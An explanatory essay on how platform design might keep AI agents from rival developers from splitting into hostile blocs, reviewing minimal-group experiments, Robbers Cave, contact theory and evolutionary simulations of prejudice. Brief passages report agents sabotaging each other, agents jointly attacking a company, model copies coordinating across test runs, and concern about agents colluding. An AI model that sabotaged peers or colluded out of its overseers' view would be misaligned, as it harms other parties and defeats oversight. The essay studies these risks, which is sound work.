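# How to structure interaction between AI agents from different developers so that they do not split into hostile blocs

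## AI agents, groups and hostile blocs

An AI agent is a language model (the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude) that acts over many steps on behalf of a person or organisation, called its principal. It uses tools such as a web browser or a code editor, and often has a memory of earlier work. Competing developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, build these models, and agents from different developers increasingly work, trade and compete with one another.

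In experiments, many AI agents treat members of their own group better than outsiders. At scale, they might divide into camps that cooperate internally and refuse to work with outsiders or sabotage them. Platform operators have some influence over this because they set the interaction structure, meaning the rules that determine which agents meet, on what task, with what information and with what payoffs. Social psychologists have studied a similar problem among people since the 1950s, but it is unclear how much of what they learned about contact between human groups applies to AI agents.

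### Where agents from different developers meet

In the AI Village, a long-running project of the research initiative AI Digest, 27 agents running on models from several rival developers work eight hours a day on goals such as opening merchandise stores or reducing global poverty. They share a group chat, email and documents. Kozobarich, who followed the project as an outside observer, describes each agent's work cycle in *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*. Each session starts with a prompt that gives the agent its identity, tools, current goal, recent chat messages and its own memory file. The agent then reasons about what to do and takes one action at a time, such as a click or a message. After 40 actions, it decides what to add to the memory file, and the next session's prompt includes the updated file.

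An agent learns most of what it knows about its peers from text. If that text shows a developer's name beside a message, the agent can use the name as a group label. *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues, 2026) points out that such information can enter through prompts, agent names and message headers, even when nobody put it there to guide behaviour.

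Agents also meet in more commercial settings. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes agents taking on more tasks in shared codebases and markets, and the company's own experiments also gave agents a shared message board. Agents can also meet through delegated errands, as when a customer's agent contacts a shop and the shop's agent answers. PYMNTS's *Meta and Sierra Build Standard for How Personal Agents Interact With Businesses* (2026) reports that Meta, Sierra, Shopify, Stripe, Walmart and others are developing an open standard for these interactions. Anthropic's researchers add that agents enter these markets without a reputation to lose or a court to appeal to, both of which help keep human strangers reasonably honest with each other.

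### The lines along which agents could divide

"Agents from different developers" suggests one obvious boundary. There are at least four others:

- The model family, meaning a line of related models. One company can build several families, so family and developer do not always coincide. Del Giudice and colleagues used family labels in the experiments where their agents split into factions.
- The principal. Two agents can run on the same model and work for rival firms, and Anthropic's researchers saw Claude agents sabotage each other after receiving clashing tasks.
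- The assigned team. Chen (2026), in *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, sorted agents at random into teams with names like Blue and Gold.
- AI versus human. *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup* (2026) examines how agents' favouritism shifts when the experimenters present the other party as a person.

These boundaries do not coincide. A buyer's agent and a seller's agent have partly opposed interests even if both run on Claude, and two agents from rival developers may serve the same firm and work toward the same goal. During a game at the AI Village in which some agents secretly played saboteurs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 accidentally revealed in the chat that it was one of them, and Claude Opus 4.5 immediately called it out. This is only an anecdote, but sharing a developer produced no visible loyalty in that case.

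### Favouritism, hostility and blocs

An agent's in-group is the group it belongs to, and an out-group is any other group. In-group favouritism means treating in-group members better than out-group members with the same record. Out-group hostility means harming or obstructing out-group members, not just helping them less. A hostile bloc is a group whose members cooperate with each other and persistently refuse, obstruct or harm outsiders.

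Suppose four agents are labeled Blue and four Gold, and each starts with ten points. In each round, a Blue agent meets one Blue peer and one Gold peer with identical records. It chooses separately for each peer whether to add up to five points, do nothing, or take away up to five.

| Pattern | To the Blue peer | To the Gold peer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even-handed | +3 | +3 | 0 |
| In-group favouritism | +5 | +1 | 4 |
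| Out-group hostility | +1 | −3 | 4 |
| Hostile bloc | +5, from every Blue agent in every round | 0 or less, from every Blue agent in every round | 5 or more |

The difference is four points under both favouritism and hostility, but the Gold peer ends the round with eleven points under favouritism and seven under hostility. An experimenter who records only the difference cannot tell favouritism from hostility. To do so, the experimenter also needs to know whether the outsider would have been better off if the two agents had never met.

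A bloc is a pattern across a group and over time, so no single choice can reveal it. It can form without anyone taking points away, because if every Blue agent gives Gold agents nothing, round after round, the Gold agents are still shut out. But a Blue agent that refuses one Gold agent because that agent cheated it is showing ordinary caution.

Many experiments cannot detect hostility. In Chen's main task, an agent divides ten points between a peer from its own team and a peer from the other team, and in one version it can also keep some. An 8–2 split is clear favouritism, but the agent cannot make anyone worse off than before.

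Brewer (1999), in *The Psychology of Prejudice*, reviewed evidence that people's love of their own group and hatred of others do not necessarily rise together, contrary to a common assumption. In a study of 30 ethnic groups in East Africa, almost all rated themselves above every other group on traits such as honesty and trustworthiness, but the correlation between how highly a group regarded itself and how much distance it kept from others was about zero. Brewer still saw risks in favouritism, because not trusting outsiders is close to actively distrusting them, and a perceived threat to the group's interests or survival can link loyalty to the group with hostility to outsiders.

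Favouritism can also do damage without hostility. Greenwald and Pettigrew (2014) argued in *With malice toward none* that favouritism is plausibly a bigger source of discrimination in the contemporary United States than hostility. The same could happen in a market of agents. If most sellers give slightly better terms to agents from their own developer, a small developer's customers will usually pay more, even though no agent set out to harm them.

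### Tajfel's minimal groups

Most experiments on favouritism among AI agents borrow from a design that the psychologist Henri Tajfel and colleagues published around 1970. They wanted to know how little it takes for people to discriminate. According to *The Minimal Group Paradigm and its maximal impact in research* (Otten, 2016), they planned to start with meaningless groups and add features one at a time until bias appeared.

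The participants were 14 and 15 years old. *Minimal Group Effect*, by Sánchez-Zavala, Corral Frías and Lucas, reports that each one guessed how many dots were on a screen or said whether they preferred paintings by Klee or Kandinsky. The experimenters then privately told each participant which group they belonged to, such as the "overestimators" or the Klee group. The groups were supposedly based on those answers but were in fact assigned at random. Each participant then awarded money to pairs of other participants, whom they knew only by a code number and a group name. Participants never met, had no history with either group and could not award anything to themselves.

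Participants made the awards by choosing from a printed grid of paired amounts, and their choices showed what they wanted. Giving 12 points to an in-group member and 11 to an out-group member is better for both than giving 11 and 9. A participant who picks 11 and 9 anyway gives up a point of the in-group's money to widen its lead from one point to two.

Bias appeared immediately, before the researchers had added anything. *An Integrative Theory of Intergroup Conflict* (Tajfel and Turner, 1979) reports that participants reliably favoured their own group. When they did, the size of their group's lead mattered more than its total. Participants also gave less to a pair of out-group members than to a pair of in-group members, even though generosity to the outsiders would have taken nothing from the in-group. Fairness was a strong influence too, though retellings of the experiment tend to leave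 this out. The bias pulled choices away from equal shares, but many stayed close to them.

Critics suspected that participants were just doing what the set-up hinted they should, since group names were the only information they had to go on. Tajfel and Turner answered that very few participants guessed the hypothesis and that those few did not always act on it. I think their better reply was that if a hint so easily produces competition between groups, and not cooperation, that still needs explaining. Otten also records a different criticism, that participants may have expected favours back from their own group, which would make their choices less disinterested than they looked.

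The basic result has held up. A 2025 study that Sánchez-Zavala and colleagues describe found favouritism in all 20 countries it covered, though its strength varied. It is less clear whether minimal groups also produce hostility. Otten concludes that the bias appears mostly when people hand out rewards and is unreliable when they hand out penalties, but the meta-analysis that Sánchez-Zavala and colleagues summarise found mixed results on this point.

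The design appeals to AI researchers because it isolates the label, so any difference in treatment has to come from group membership. Some researchers modify it. *Truth or Tribe* (2026), for example, replaces arbitrary groups with agents whose assigned personas are more or less alike. The original design's weakness is that real agents meet with histories, stakes and conflicting instructions, all of which Tajfel deliberately removed. That matters because Chen found that the label alone has little effect once giving leaves the agent worse off.

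### The donation game

Theorists who model cooperation usually start from the donation game. One player can pay a cost *c* to give another a benefit *b*, where *b* is greater than *c*. An agent might spend computing time worth 1 point checking another agent's code, and save it errors worth 3. *Evolution of Cooperation in Social Dilemmas on Complex Networks* sets out the four possible payoffs when two players each decide whether to give:

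- If both give, each earns *b* − *c*, here 2 points.
- If neither gives, each earns 0.
- If only one gives, the giver earns −*c* (−1) and the receiver earns *b* (3).

A player earns *c* more by not giving, whatever the other player does. If neither gives, both get nothing, although they could have had 2 points each if both had given. Cooperation therefore needs further support, such as the prospect of meeting again, or indirect reciprocity, which means helping those known to have helped others.

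The game also shows how much agents lose when groups refuse to give to each other. An agent's out-group interaction rate, *q*, is the share of its interactions that are with other groups. If everybody gives to everybody, the average payoff per meeting is *b* − *c*. If everybody gives only to their own group, it falls to (1 − *q*)(*b* − *c*). With the numbers above and half of all meetings across groups, agents earn 1 point per meeting instead of 2. With only a tenth of meetings across groups, they earn 1.8, so groups that seldom meet lose little by refusing each other and have little reason to stop. Because the basic game has no move for harming anyone, it can represent a bloc that refuses outsiders but not one that sabotages them.

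### Has a split happened?

As of early December 2026, nobody has documented a large-scale split between different developers' agents. In the best-known incidents, agents from a single developer cooperated when they should not have, or on something they should not have done. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson's August 2026 post for the Cooperative AI Foundation, discusses OpenAI agents that jointly attacked the AI company Hugging Face, copies of Anthropic's Mythos 5 that coordinated across separate test runs, and hackers who divided an espionage campaign among Claude sub-agents.

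*I study tribal psychology and build AI agents for my business students* (Morris, 2026) suggests that rogue agents may be forming tribes, but it is an opinion piece prompted by the OpenAI case. *AI Competitors Team to Prevent Agentic Fragmentation* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that rival companies are writing common protocols so that their agents can communicate. The fragmentation they want to avoid is technical, but it could still leave agents dealing mostly with agents like themselves, even without favouritism.

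The lack of a documented split into hostile blocs is only weakly reassuring. Anthropic's researchers describe true multi-agent systems as still in their infancy, so agents from different developers have had few chances to split on a large scale.

There are four main positions on how to prevent hostile blocs from forming among AI agents from different developers. Supporters of the first, friendly contact, would have these agents work together as equals towards shared goals. They rely on research in which such contact made human groups less prejudiced.

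Another view is that whether agents split into hostile blocs depends mainly on which agents interact and whose strategies they copy. The evidence comes from evolutionary-game models, in which a population changes over time as its members imitate strategies that have earned high payoffs.

People who favor starting with incentives expect agents to clash when their tasks or payoffs conflict, even if their earlier dealings were friendly. They propose changing the payoffs and holding each group responsible when its members wrong outsiders.

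Some people think close ties between groups of agents are dangerous in themselves, because well-connected agents can collude or pass on bad behaviour. They would limit those ties and keep some agents separate enough to act as a check on the rest.

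## The case for friendly, cooperative contact

As the United States began to desegregate in the 1940s, social scientists disagreed about whether living and working side by side would lead Black and white Americans to mutual understanding or open conflict. *Intergroup Contact Theory*, by Müller, Ninković and colleagues, describes early evidence from a 1946 survey of white seamen in the merchant marine, where crews were newly mixed. Those who had never sailed with a Black crewmate were the most prejudiced, and those who had done so on four or more voyages were the least. Birthplace and schooling made little difference.

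A ship is an unusually favourable setting for contact because the crew depend on each other to stay alive. In *The Nature of Prejudice* (1954), the psychologist Gordon Allport tried to work out which features of such settings mattered. He set out what is now called the contact hypothesis, which holds that contact between groups reduces prejudice under the right conditions and can backfire without them.

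### Allport's four conditions

- Equal status. The groups meet as equals in the situation itself, whatever their standing elsewhere. If people only ever meet outsiders who work under them, contact tends to confirm the ranking that their prejudice rests on.
- Common goals. Both groups want the same result and both gain from it, so an outsider's skill becomes good news.
- Cooperation. The groups have to work together to get there. People can want the same thing and still pursue it separately, in which case they learn little about each other.
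- Support from authority, law or custom. If a teacher, an employer or the law backs the contact, people who are friendly to outsiders run less risk of looking disloyal to their own side.

Allport hoped that people who met in this way would come to see each other as individuals and teammates, and eventually as part of a shared "us". Later researchers disagreed about whether seeing others as individuals is the same as seeing them as part of a shared "us".

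### Robbers Cave

The most famous study of how to reconcile hostile groups took place at a summer camp in Robbers Cave State Park, Oklahoma, in 1954. The psychologist Muzafer Sherif and his team recruited 22 boys aged 11 and 12. In *Intergroup Conflict and Cooperation*, Sherif, Harvey and colleagues (1961) explain that they wanted boys who were as alike as possible: middle-class, Protestant, doing well at school and strangers to one another. If these boys became enemies, differences in background could not be the reason. The researchers posed as camp staff, and the boys did not know they were in an experiment.

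In the first stage, the staff kept two groups of boys apart and gave each one tasks that needed teamwork. Each group soon had its own leaders, rules, favourite places and name (the Rattlers and the Eagles).

The second stage was a tournament, with knives and trophies for the winners and nothing for the losers. The groups insulted each other, burned flags and raided each other's cabins. By the end, neither wanted further contact with the other. Cooperation within each group was strongest when hostility between the groups peaked, so teaching a group to cooperate internally does not make it friendlier to outsiders.

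In the third stage, the staff tried to repair the damage, first with contact alone. Seven times in less than two days, they brought the groups together for a harmless or pleasant activity, such as watching a film, eating a meal or setting off firecrackers on the Fourth of July, and then walked away. The boys stayed with their own group and traded insults. When one Rattler noticed that their pencils were "Eagle" brand, he dropped his, and most of the other Rattlers did the same. Two of the meals turned into food fights.

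The staff then arranged problems that mattered to both groups and that neither could solve alone, which Sherif called superordinate goals. They began by secretly cutting off the camp's drinking water and stuffing sacking into the tap on the storage tank. Search parties from both groups inspected the pipeline, met at the tank and took turns pulling at the sacking. The boys mixed happily while they worked, but at supper that evening the two groups threw food at each other again.

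The next day the groups pooled their money to rent *Treasure Island*. Two days after that, on a camping trip, the truck that was supposed to fetch lunch apparently would not start. The boys pulled it with the rope they had used against each other in the tug-of-war, then prepared lunch together. On the last full day, most of them wanted to go home on the same bus.

Sherif's *Superordinate Goals in the Reduction of Intergroup Conflict* reports that after the shared tasks, 23 percent of one group's friendship choices and 36 percent of the other's were members of the rival group. Earlier, almost all had been within their own group. The share of the harshest ratings, such as saying that everyone in the rival group was "sneaky", fell from 21 to 1.5 percent in one group and from 36.5 to 6 percent in the other.

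The boys had also met as equals at the meals and films, so equal status was not enough to end the hostility. In the shared tasks, they needed each other's help. It took several such tasks, since the effect of the first had worn off by supper.

### The camp that stayed friendly

Robbers Cave was the last of three camps, and the second, in 1953, did not support Sherif's theory. Platow and Hunter (2014), in *Necessarily collectivistic*, report that the boys at the 1953 camp spent time together and made friends before the staff divided them. When the two groups competed, they were good sports and helped each other. The staff then faked a raid on one of the cabins so that the boys there would blame the other group.

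The writer Gina Perry investigated the camps for her book *The Lost Boys*. According to *Them and Us* (2018), a review of the book in the Dublin Review of Books, the boys at the 1953 camp settled every dispute that the staff provoked, and Sherif disowned the result. For Robbers Cave, he dropped the getting-acquainted phase, and an assistant picked athletic boys who would play to win. The staff let the Eagles cheat at tug-of-war and encouraged the boys' sabotage. Herbert Kelman, a psychologist who had worked on the 1953 camp, thought the team had steered the boys into conflict and then out of it.

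The events probably happened much as Sherif's team described. Perry (2018), in *Behind the mask of science is the art of narrative*, writes that the men she interviewed sixty years later often remembered little, but what they did remember was surprisingly consistent with the official record. Sherif's explanation is more doubtful, because adults pushed the boys towards hostility and the study therefore cannot show that competition alone would have produced it.

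The study is also a poor comparison of ordinary contact with shared goals. Ordinary contact lasted less than two days, straight after the tournament, while the shared tasks lasted about four. Some of the improvement may have come from tempers cooling, and there was no comparison pair of groups that just kept eating and watching films together. The study still shows that groups in open conflict can use friendly occasions to continue it, and that a large improvement can coincide with a series of joint tasks.

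The 1953 camp may be more encouraging for supporters of contact than the other camp. Boys who were already friends competed without becoming enemies, and Platow and Hunter say that an independent replication by Tyerman and Spencer in 1983 found the same. If so, contact does the most good before rival groups have formed.

### Pettigrew and Tropp's meta-analysis

Two groups of boys are not much evidence on their own. In *A Meta-Analytic Test of Intergroup Contact Theory*, Pettigrew and Tropp (2006) combined all the studies they could find from 1940 to 2000 that related face-to-face contact between groups to individual people's prejudice. The 515 studies included 713 separate samples and covered about 250,000 people in 38 countries. About half the samples concerned race or ethnicity, and the rest other groups, such as gay, elderly or disabled people.

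The average correlation between contact and prejudice was about −0.21, where 0 means no relationship and −1 means a perfect inverse relationship. Differences in contact statistically accounted for only about 4 percent of the variation in prejudice (−0.21 squared), but more contact was associated with less prejudice in 94 percent of samples.

| Samples | Number | Average correlation | Rough equivalent in SD |
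|---|---|---|---|
| All | 713 | −0.21 | 0.43 |
| Programmes designed to meet Allport's conditions | 134 | −0.29 | 0.60 |
| No such programme | 562 | −0.20 | 0.42 |
| Participants could not choose whether to have contact | 116 | −0.28 | 0.58 |
| True experiments | 36 | −0.34 | 0.71 |

Pettigrew and Tropp found that contact was linked to lower prejudice at least as strongly in studies where people had no choice about the contact. This suggests that the link does not arise merely because prejudiced people avoid outsiders. An example of contact without choice comes from around 1950, when two housing projects in New York assigned apartments without regard to race, while two in Newark put Black and white tenants in separate buildings. White women in the mixed projects thought more highly of their Black neighbours than those in the segregated projects did.

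The true experiments had the largest average effect, but they made up only 5 percent of the samples. In one of the six checks for missing unpublished studies, the overall effect disappeared, though an effect about half as large remained in the samples with the best comparison groups. Müller and colleagues summarise more recent preregistered randomised trials, in which the average effect was only about 0.1 SD.

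Contact reduced prejudice more under Allport's conditions, but most of the effect occurred without them. Some of the studies came from settings that met almost none of the conditions. In the last years of apartheid, for example, white South African housewives who had close contact with their Black domestic workers held slightly more favourable views of Africans in general (the correlation between contact and prejudice was −0.09). Pettigrew and Tropp concluded that the conditions make contact work better but are not essential.

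They could not tell which condition mattered most, because programmes that met one usually met others. Programmes with only official backing did as well as those with two or more conditions. This might suggest that official backing matters most, but Pettigrew and Tropp warned against relying on it alone, because official support for contact between competing or unequal groups can make them more hostile. More than a decade later, Paluck, Green and Green (2019), in *What we have learned since Pettigrew and Tropp*, noted that researchers had still not tested the conditions systematically. Supporters of contact can therefore recommend the full set of conditions with some confidence, but cannot say which ones a platform operator could drop.

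### How contact might change people

Pettigrew and Tropp's simplest explanation is that people tend to like what is familiar. That would account for contact helping even in poor conditions. Psychologists have concentrated on three more specific mechanisms:

- Less anxiety. People who expect to be embarrassed, rejected or exploited by outsiders avoid them or behave stiffly around them. A few uneventful meetings weaken that expectation.
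- More empathy. Somebody who has worked beside an outsider finds it easier to imagine how things look from the other side, and to care how they turn out.
- More knowledge. Contact supplies facts that contradict stereotypes.

Of the three, knowledge seems to matter least. In a 2008 follow-up meta-analysis, Pettigrew and Tropp found that lower anxiety and greater empathy each explained more of contact's effect than greater knowledge did. This ranking is less certain than it looks because much of the underlying data was correlational, and calm and empathetic people may also seek out more contact.

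The Robbers Cave experiment fits this ranking. Sherif never tried telling the boys good things about the other group, because earlier research had found that information has little effect when it is unrelated to what a group currently wants. In his view, hostile groups ignore favourable facts or reinterpret them to fit the stereotype. Sherif and colleagues observed that once the boys were working together, they began to ask about the other group unprompted. Information may help mainly after something else has made people willing to listen.

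### Whether group membership should stay visible

A Rattler who becomes friends with an Eagle might come to think better of Eagles in general, or he might decide that his friend is not really like the others. Which happens may depend on whether he still thinks of his friend as an Eagle. In the 1980s, psychologists drew opposite lessons from this.

Marilynn Brewer and Norman Miller argued in 1984 that contact should make group membership matter less. People should get to know each other as individuals until the category is no longer a useful guide to how to treat someone. As long as the labels remain prominent, each meeting risks becoming another anxious encounter between "us" and "them".

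Miles Hewstone and Rupert Brown replied in 1986 that this approach could improve attitudes toward an individual without improving attitudes toward their group. If people aren't thinking about group membership during a pleasant meeting, they have no reason to connect the good experience to other members of the group. Hewstone and Brown wanted membership to stay visible, with each group making a distinct and valued contribution to the shared task.

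In an experiment that David Wilder published in 1984, students worked with a woman who supposedly came from a rival college. Their opinion of the college improved only if she was pleasant and also seemed typical of its students. If she was pleasant but untypical, their opinion hardly changed. But bad experiences can affect opinion of a whole group in the same way, so visible labels make every meeting matter more.

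Pettigrew and Tropp's figures suggest that the benefit of contact usually extends beyond the people met to their whole group. Contact's average correlation with prejudice towards the people met was −0.23, and with prejudice towards their whole group it was −0.21. But the comparison does not show how prominent the labels should be, because the studies did not systematically vary their prominence.

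Sherif firmly favored keeping groups intact. He could have calmed the camp by offering prizes for individual achievement, but he thought this had little to do with real conflicts, in which people act as members of groups. The boys seem to have agreed with him when they rented their film. Each group paid about $3.50, and both considered this fair even though it came to 31 cents for each of the eleven Rattlers and 39 cents for each of the nine Eagles (two had gone home).

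Samuel Gaertner and John Dovidio proposed a third answer, the common in-group identity model. They argued that contact works best when members of both groups come to see themselves as part of one larger group, because people then extend the favouritism they show their own side to the former outsiders. Teaching material from JoVE, a publisher of science videos, applies the idea to Robbers Cave: boys pulling the truck could think of themselves as members of one camp, and by the journey home they were all Oklahomans, singing "Oklahoma".

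Gaertner, Dovidio and colleagues tested the model in 1989 by bringing together pairs of three-person groups. They encouraged some pairs to see themselves as one group of six and others to see themselves as six separate individuals. Both approaches reduced bias, the first by making people like the former outsiders more and the second by making them like their former teammates less. This is a good reason to prefer a shared group to no groups, at least if the aim is more cooperation and not just equal treatment.

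Forming a larger group has two problems. If the old membership disappears completely, goodwill may again fail to reach outsiders who were never part of the merger. Gaertner and Dovidio later proposed a dual identity to address this, in which people keep their original group and also belong to the larger one, like players from rival clubs on a national team. The second problem is that the larger group has outsiders too. Sherif had united two hostile groups at his 1949 camp by giving them a common enemy, but he refused to repeat this at Robbers Cave because it reconciles some groups by starting a bigger conflict with others.

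### What a supporter would predict for AI agents

Supporters of contact would predict that agents from different developers will treat each other more even-handedly if they repeatedly do work that none of them can finish alone, with equal permissions and the platform operator's explicit backing. Putting them in a shared chat with no joint task would do little, and agents already in conflict might use it to trade accusations. Contact should ideally start before the agents compete, while their memory files contain no grievances. Supporters would disagree about whether to show developers' names. Those who follow Brewer and Miller would hide them, while those who follow Hewstone and Brown would show them so that a Claude agent's good experience with one DeepSeek agent carries over to others. Gaertner and Dovidio's dual identity suggests showing the developer's name beside the name of a shared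 team. The test would be how fairly the agents treat unfamiliar agents from the other developer once the team no longer exists. If they were no fairer than agents that had done similar work without agents from other developers, contact would have failed, perhaps because nothing in a language model has the effect that lower anxiety and greater empathy have in people.

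## The case for changing who meets and who learns from whom

Evolutionary game theorists can explain blocs without assuming that agents have anything like anxiety or empathy. If helping only insiders earns more than helping everyone, agents that copy successful agents will adopt that strategy, and the population can split into blocs even though no agent set out to form one.

If that is how blocs form, the way to prevent them is to stop favouritism from spreading or from benefiting the agents that practise it. A platform operator could change how often agents meet outsiders, whose strategies they copy, and who can see how they have treated others. Successful strategies can spread among AI agents even though the agents do not reproduce. An agent may read another agent's notes, a firm may switch to whichever prompt earned it the most, and a developer may train its next model on records of tasks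 that went well.

### Hammond and Axelrod's ethnocentrism model

In 2006, the political scientists Ross Hammond and Robert Axelrod published a simulation in which favouritism evolved among very simple agents. Each agent occupied one square of a grid and had a visible group tag. One fixed rule determined whether it helped neighbours with its own tag, and another determined whether it helped neighbours with a different tag. An agent could therefore help everybody, nobody, only insiders or only outsiders. Agents that helped only insiders were "ethnocentric".

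At every step, each agent played a one-off game with each neighbour, with the same payoffs as the donation game. Agents that earned more were more likely to have offspring, which inherited their parent's tag and rules (apart from occasional mutations) and settled on an empty square next to it. De, Gelfand and colleagues (2015) rebuilt the model with four groups in *The Inevitability of Ethnocentrism Revisited*. Agents that helped everybody were common for a while before ethnocentric agents took over.

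Ethnocentric agents win largely because offspring stay near their parents. An agent's neighbours tend to be relatives with the same tag and the same rules, so an agent that helps insiders mostly helps agents that help it back. At the edges of these clusters, where agents with different tags meet, an ethnocentric agent accepts help from neighbours that help everybody and gives them none in return. Agents that help nobody do badly because they are surrounded by their own offspring, which do not help either.

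De and colleagues then gave agents a memory and let them move. Some agents judged a partner by their last encounter with anyone in its group, and others by their last encounter with that particular partner. When nobody moved, those that judged by group made up about 75 percent of the population. When more than about 2 percent of agents moved to a random empty square at each step, about 80 percent judged partners individually, and most of these did whatever the partner had done last time. Movement breaks up the clusters, so agents can no longer get by on dealing with insiders alone, and a tag becomes a less reliable sign of how an agent will behave. Cooperation broke down when more than about 10 percent moved at each step, and too much mixing also backfires in several other models.

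Hammond and Axelrod argued that favouritism helps cooperation survive among selfish agents. *The Geography of Ethnocentrism* disputes this because more cooperation evolves in their model when the groups are removed. It also reports that their findings are sensitive to the geography they assumed. Lima, Hadzibeganovic and Stauffer (2009), in *Evolution of ethnocentrism on undirected and directed Barabási-Albert networks*, found that the spread of favouritism depends heavily on the shape of the network connecting agents. The model is therefore a weak basis for predicting that AI agents will become ethnocentric, since their only neighbourhood is the one a platform gives them. But this sensitivity supports the view that whoever decides which agents meet has a lot of influence over the result.

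### Whitaker, Colombo and Rand's simulation

Hammond and Axelrod's agents had no reputations. Whitaker, Colombo and Rand (2018), in *Indirect Reciprocity and the Evolution of Prejudicial Groups*, studied agents that do, and that therefore have something to lose by refusing outsiders. Their model has 100 agents. Each has a fixed trait, which places it in one of several subpopulations (usually five of equal size), and a prejudice level of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, which can change. An agent's in-group consists of the agents that share both its trait and its prejudice level. One generation runs as follows:

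1. The program picks a possible donor at random, 5,000 times. Each time, the possible recipient comes from the donor's in-group with a certain probability, and otherwise from outside it.
2. The donor compares its own reputation with the recipient's, on a scale from −5 to +5. If the recipient is an outsider, the donor first multiplies the recipient's reputation by one minus its own prejudice level. It then follows three yes-or-no rules, which determine whether it helps recipients that rank above it, level with it or below it.
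3. Helping raises the donor's reputation by one point. Refusing lowers it by one point, unless the recipient ranked below the donor, which counts as a good reason to refuse. Each agent has two reputations: a universal one, which ignores prejudice, and an in-group one, which allows for it.
4. After the 5,000 games, each agent has a 10 percent chance of replacing its strategy, including its prejudice level, with a copy of another agent's. It chooses from its in-group with a certain probability and otherwise from the whole population. Agents that have earned more are more likely to be its model. Each part of the copied strategy has a 1 percent chance of mutating.

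Suppose a donor's in-group and universal reputations are both 3, and it meets an outsider whose universal reputation is 4. The rule that usually evolves is to help anyone whose reputation is at least equal to the donor's own, so an unprejudiced donor helps. A donor with a prejudice level of 0.5 counts the 4 as a 2 and refuses. Its own group accepts the refusal because 2 is less than 3, so its in-group reputation stays at 3. Outsiders do not accept this excuse, and its universal reputation drops to 2. Whether prejudice benefits an agent therefore depends on how much it needs outsiders.

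Whitaker and colleagues first let everything evolve, including how often agents met insiders and how often they copied them. No agent was prejudiced at the start. Within 10,000 generations, prejudice was widespread and agents mostly met and copied members of their own group. Prejudice began with a few mutants, which kept what they would have given up to help outsiders that might never help them back. As it spread, agents that still helped outsiders received less and less help in return, which increased the advantage of being prejudiced. Cooperation also increased, but within groups.

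### More meetings, wider copying and more groups

In the other runs, Whitaker and colleagues set the rates of interaction and copying themselves, as a platform operator might. When 90 percent of meetings were with outsiders, agents depended on outsiders for help. A good universal reputation became valuable, and prejudice stayed rare. Prejudiced groups still established themselves at 60 percent, and keeping prejudice low required more than about 80 percent.

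That is less extreme than it sounds, because if five groups of equal size mix at random, about 80 percent of an agent's meetings are with other groups. With two groups, only about half would be, so the operator would have to steer agents towards outsiders.

Copying from the whole population lowered average prejudice at every interaction rate, even when agents seldom met outsiders. An agent that looks beyond its own group can find strategies that succeed there, including those of unprejudiced agents with good universal reputations. But the results also varied more, with occasional outbreaks of strong prejudice. When agents did half or more of their copying from the whole population, the standard deviation in the level of prejudice was 0.3 to 0.4 unless out-group meetings were very frequent. When they did only a tenth of their copying that way, it was at most 0.18. This variation matters to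 an operator because the averages cover ten runs, while a real platform runs only once and could have one of these outbreaks.

Three quite different combinations produced about the same amount of cooperation, 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Meetings with outsiders | Copying from the whole population | Average prejudice (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 90–100% | 50% | 0–0.1 |
| 30–80% | 70% | 0.3–0.4 |
| 10–20% | 10% | 0.6–0.7 |

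An operator that tracked only how often agents help each other would see no difference between the first population and the last.

More subpopulations helped to reverse prejudice once it was universal, but only when 90 percent of meetings were with outsiders. This is because a few unprejudiced mutants with the same trait all belong to one in-group, so every outsider they meet is prejudiced. If such mutants appear in several subpopulations, they count as outsiders to each other and can help each other across group boundaries.

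Whitaker and colleagues found that prejudice was much higher when a population was split into groups of 90 and 10 than when it was split into two groups of 50. In both cases, half of all meetings and half of all copying took place within the group. In a small group, one prejudiced agent that does well makes up a large share of the agents available to copy, so its strategy spreads quickly. Agents in the large group can then pick it up by copying from the whole population, although such copying usually reduces prejudice. This is one of the more worrying results for AI developers, who are very unlikely to have equal numbers of agents on a platform.

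At the end of the paper, Whitaker and colleagues apply their findings to autonomous machines that occasionally need each other's resources but may never meet the same partner twice. They note that research on human contact depends on sophisticated cognition, whereas their agents only compared numbers and copied what succeeded. They conclude that populations of simple machines could also become prejudiced. Their result shows that prejudice does not require a human mind, but they did not test any machines, so it leaves open how likely prejudice is in agents that arrive with habits from training.

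### Treating outsiders as all alike

Blocs can also form without any copying. *Outgroup Homogeneity Bias Causes Ingroup Favoritism* (Montrey and Shultz, 2019) simulated 1,000 agents in two arbitrary groups, with each agent linked to ten random neighbours. Helping took 1 point from the helper and gave the recipient 3. Each agent tracked how often a neighbour had helped when the agent itself helped and when it refused. It then helped if it estimated that doing so raised its chance of getting help by more than one third, the ratio of the helper's loss to the recipient's gain.

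When agents kept a separate tally for each neighbour, cooperation reached about 84 percent, and group membership made no difference. Montrey and Shultz then changed only how agents tracked outsiders, giving them one tally for all the outsiders in a group instead of one for each. (Psychologists call the human version of this out-group homogeneity, the tendency to see outsiders as more alike than insiders.) Cooperation with outsiders rose quickly at first and then collapsed.

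Suppose a Gold agent refuses to help a Blue one by mistake, as the agents did in 1 percent of their moves. The Blue agent does not know which Gold agent refused, so it lowers its estimate of all of them and stops helping its other Gold neighbours. Those neighbours then lower their estimate of all Blue agents, and the refusals spread. The same mistake between two Blue agents affects only those two, and they usually recover.

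With more groups, fewer of an agent's neighbours share a group, so a cascade affects fewer bystanders. If an agent's ten neighbours all come from different groups, judging them by group is the same as judging them individually. Raising the benefit of cooperation relative to what the cooperator gives up also helped. Cutting the number of neighbours helped with 20 groups, but with two groups, favouritism remained strong even among agents with only three neighbours.

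For AI agents, the equivalent of a single tally could be a line in a memory file such as "DeepSeek agents do not deliver", with no record of which agent failed or on what task. A platform could make this less likely by giving every agent a lasting identifier and attaching complaints to it. Hiding developers' names would not be enough if the agents could still guess them.

### Judging outsiders by their group's reputation

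Judging outsiders by their group's reputation does not always lead to favouritism. *Ingroup favoritism and intergroup cooperation under indirect reciprocity based on group reputation* (Masuda, 2012) models agents who know whether each member of their own group has a good or bad reputation, but know only the group's reputation when dealing with outsiders. Masuda checked all 65,536 combinations of a rule for helping and a norm for judging others. In 270 of them, insiders always helped each other and neither a lone deviant nor a deviant group could do better. Agents helped everybody in 18 of the 270, helped outsiders half the time in 12, and never helped outsiders in the remaining 240. These counts are not probabilities, because Masuda did not model how a population arrives at a given combination.

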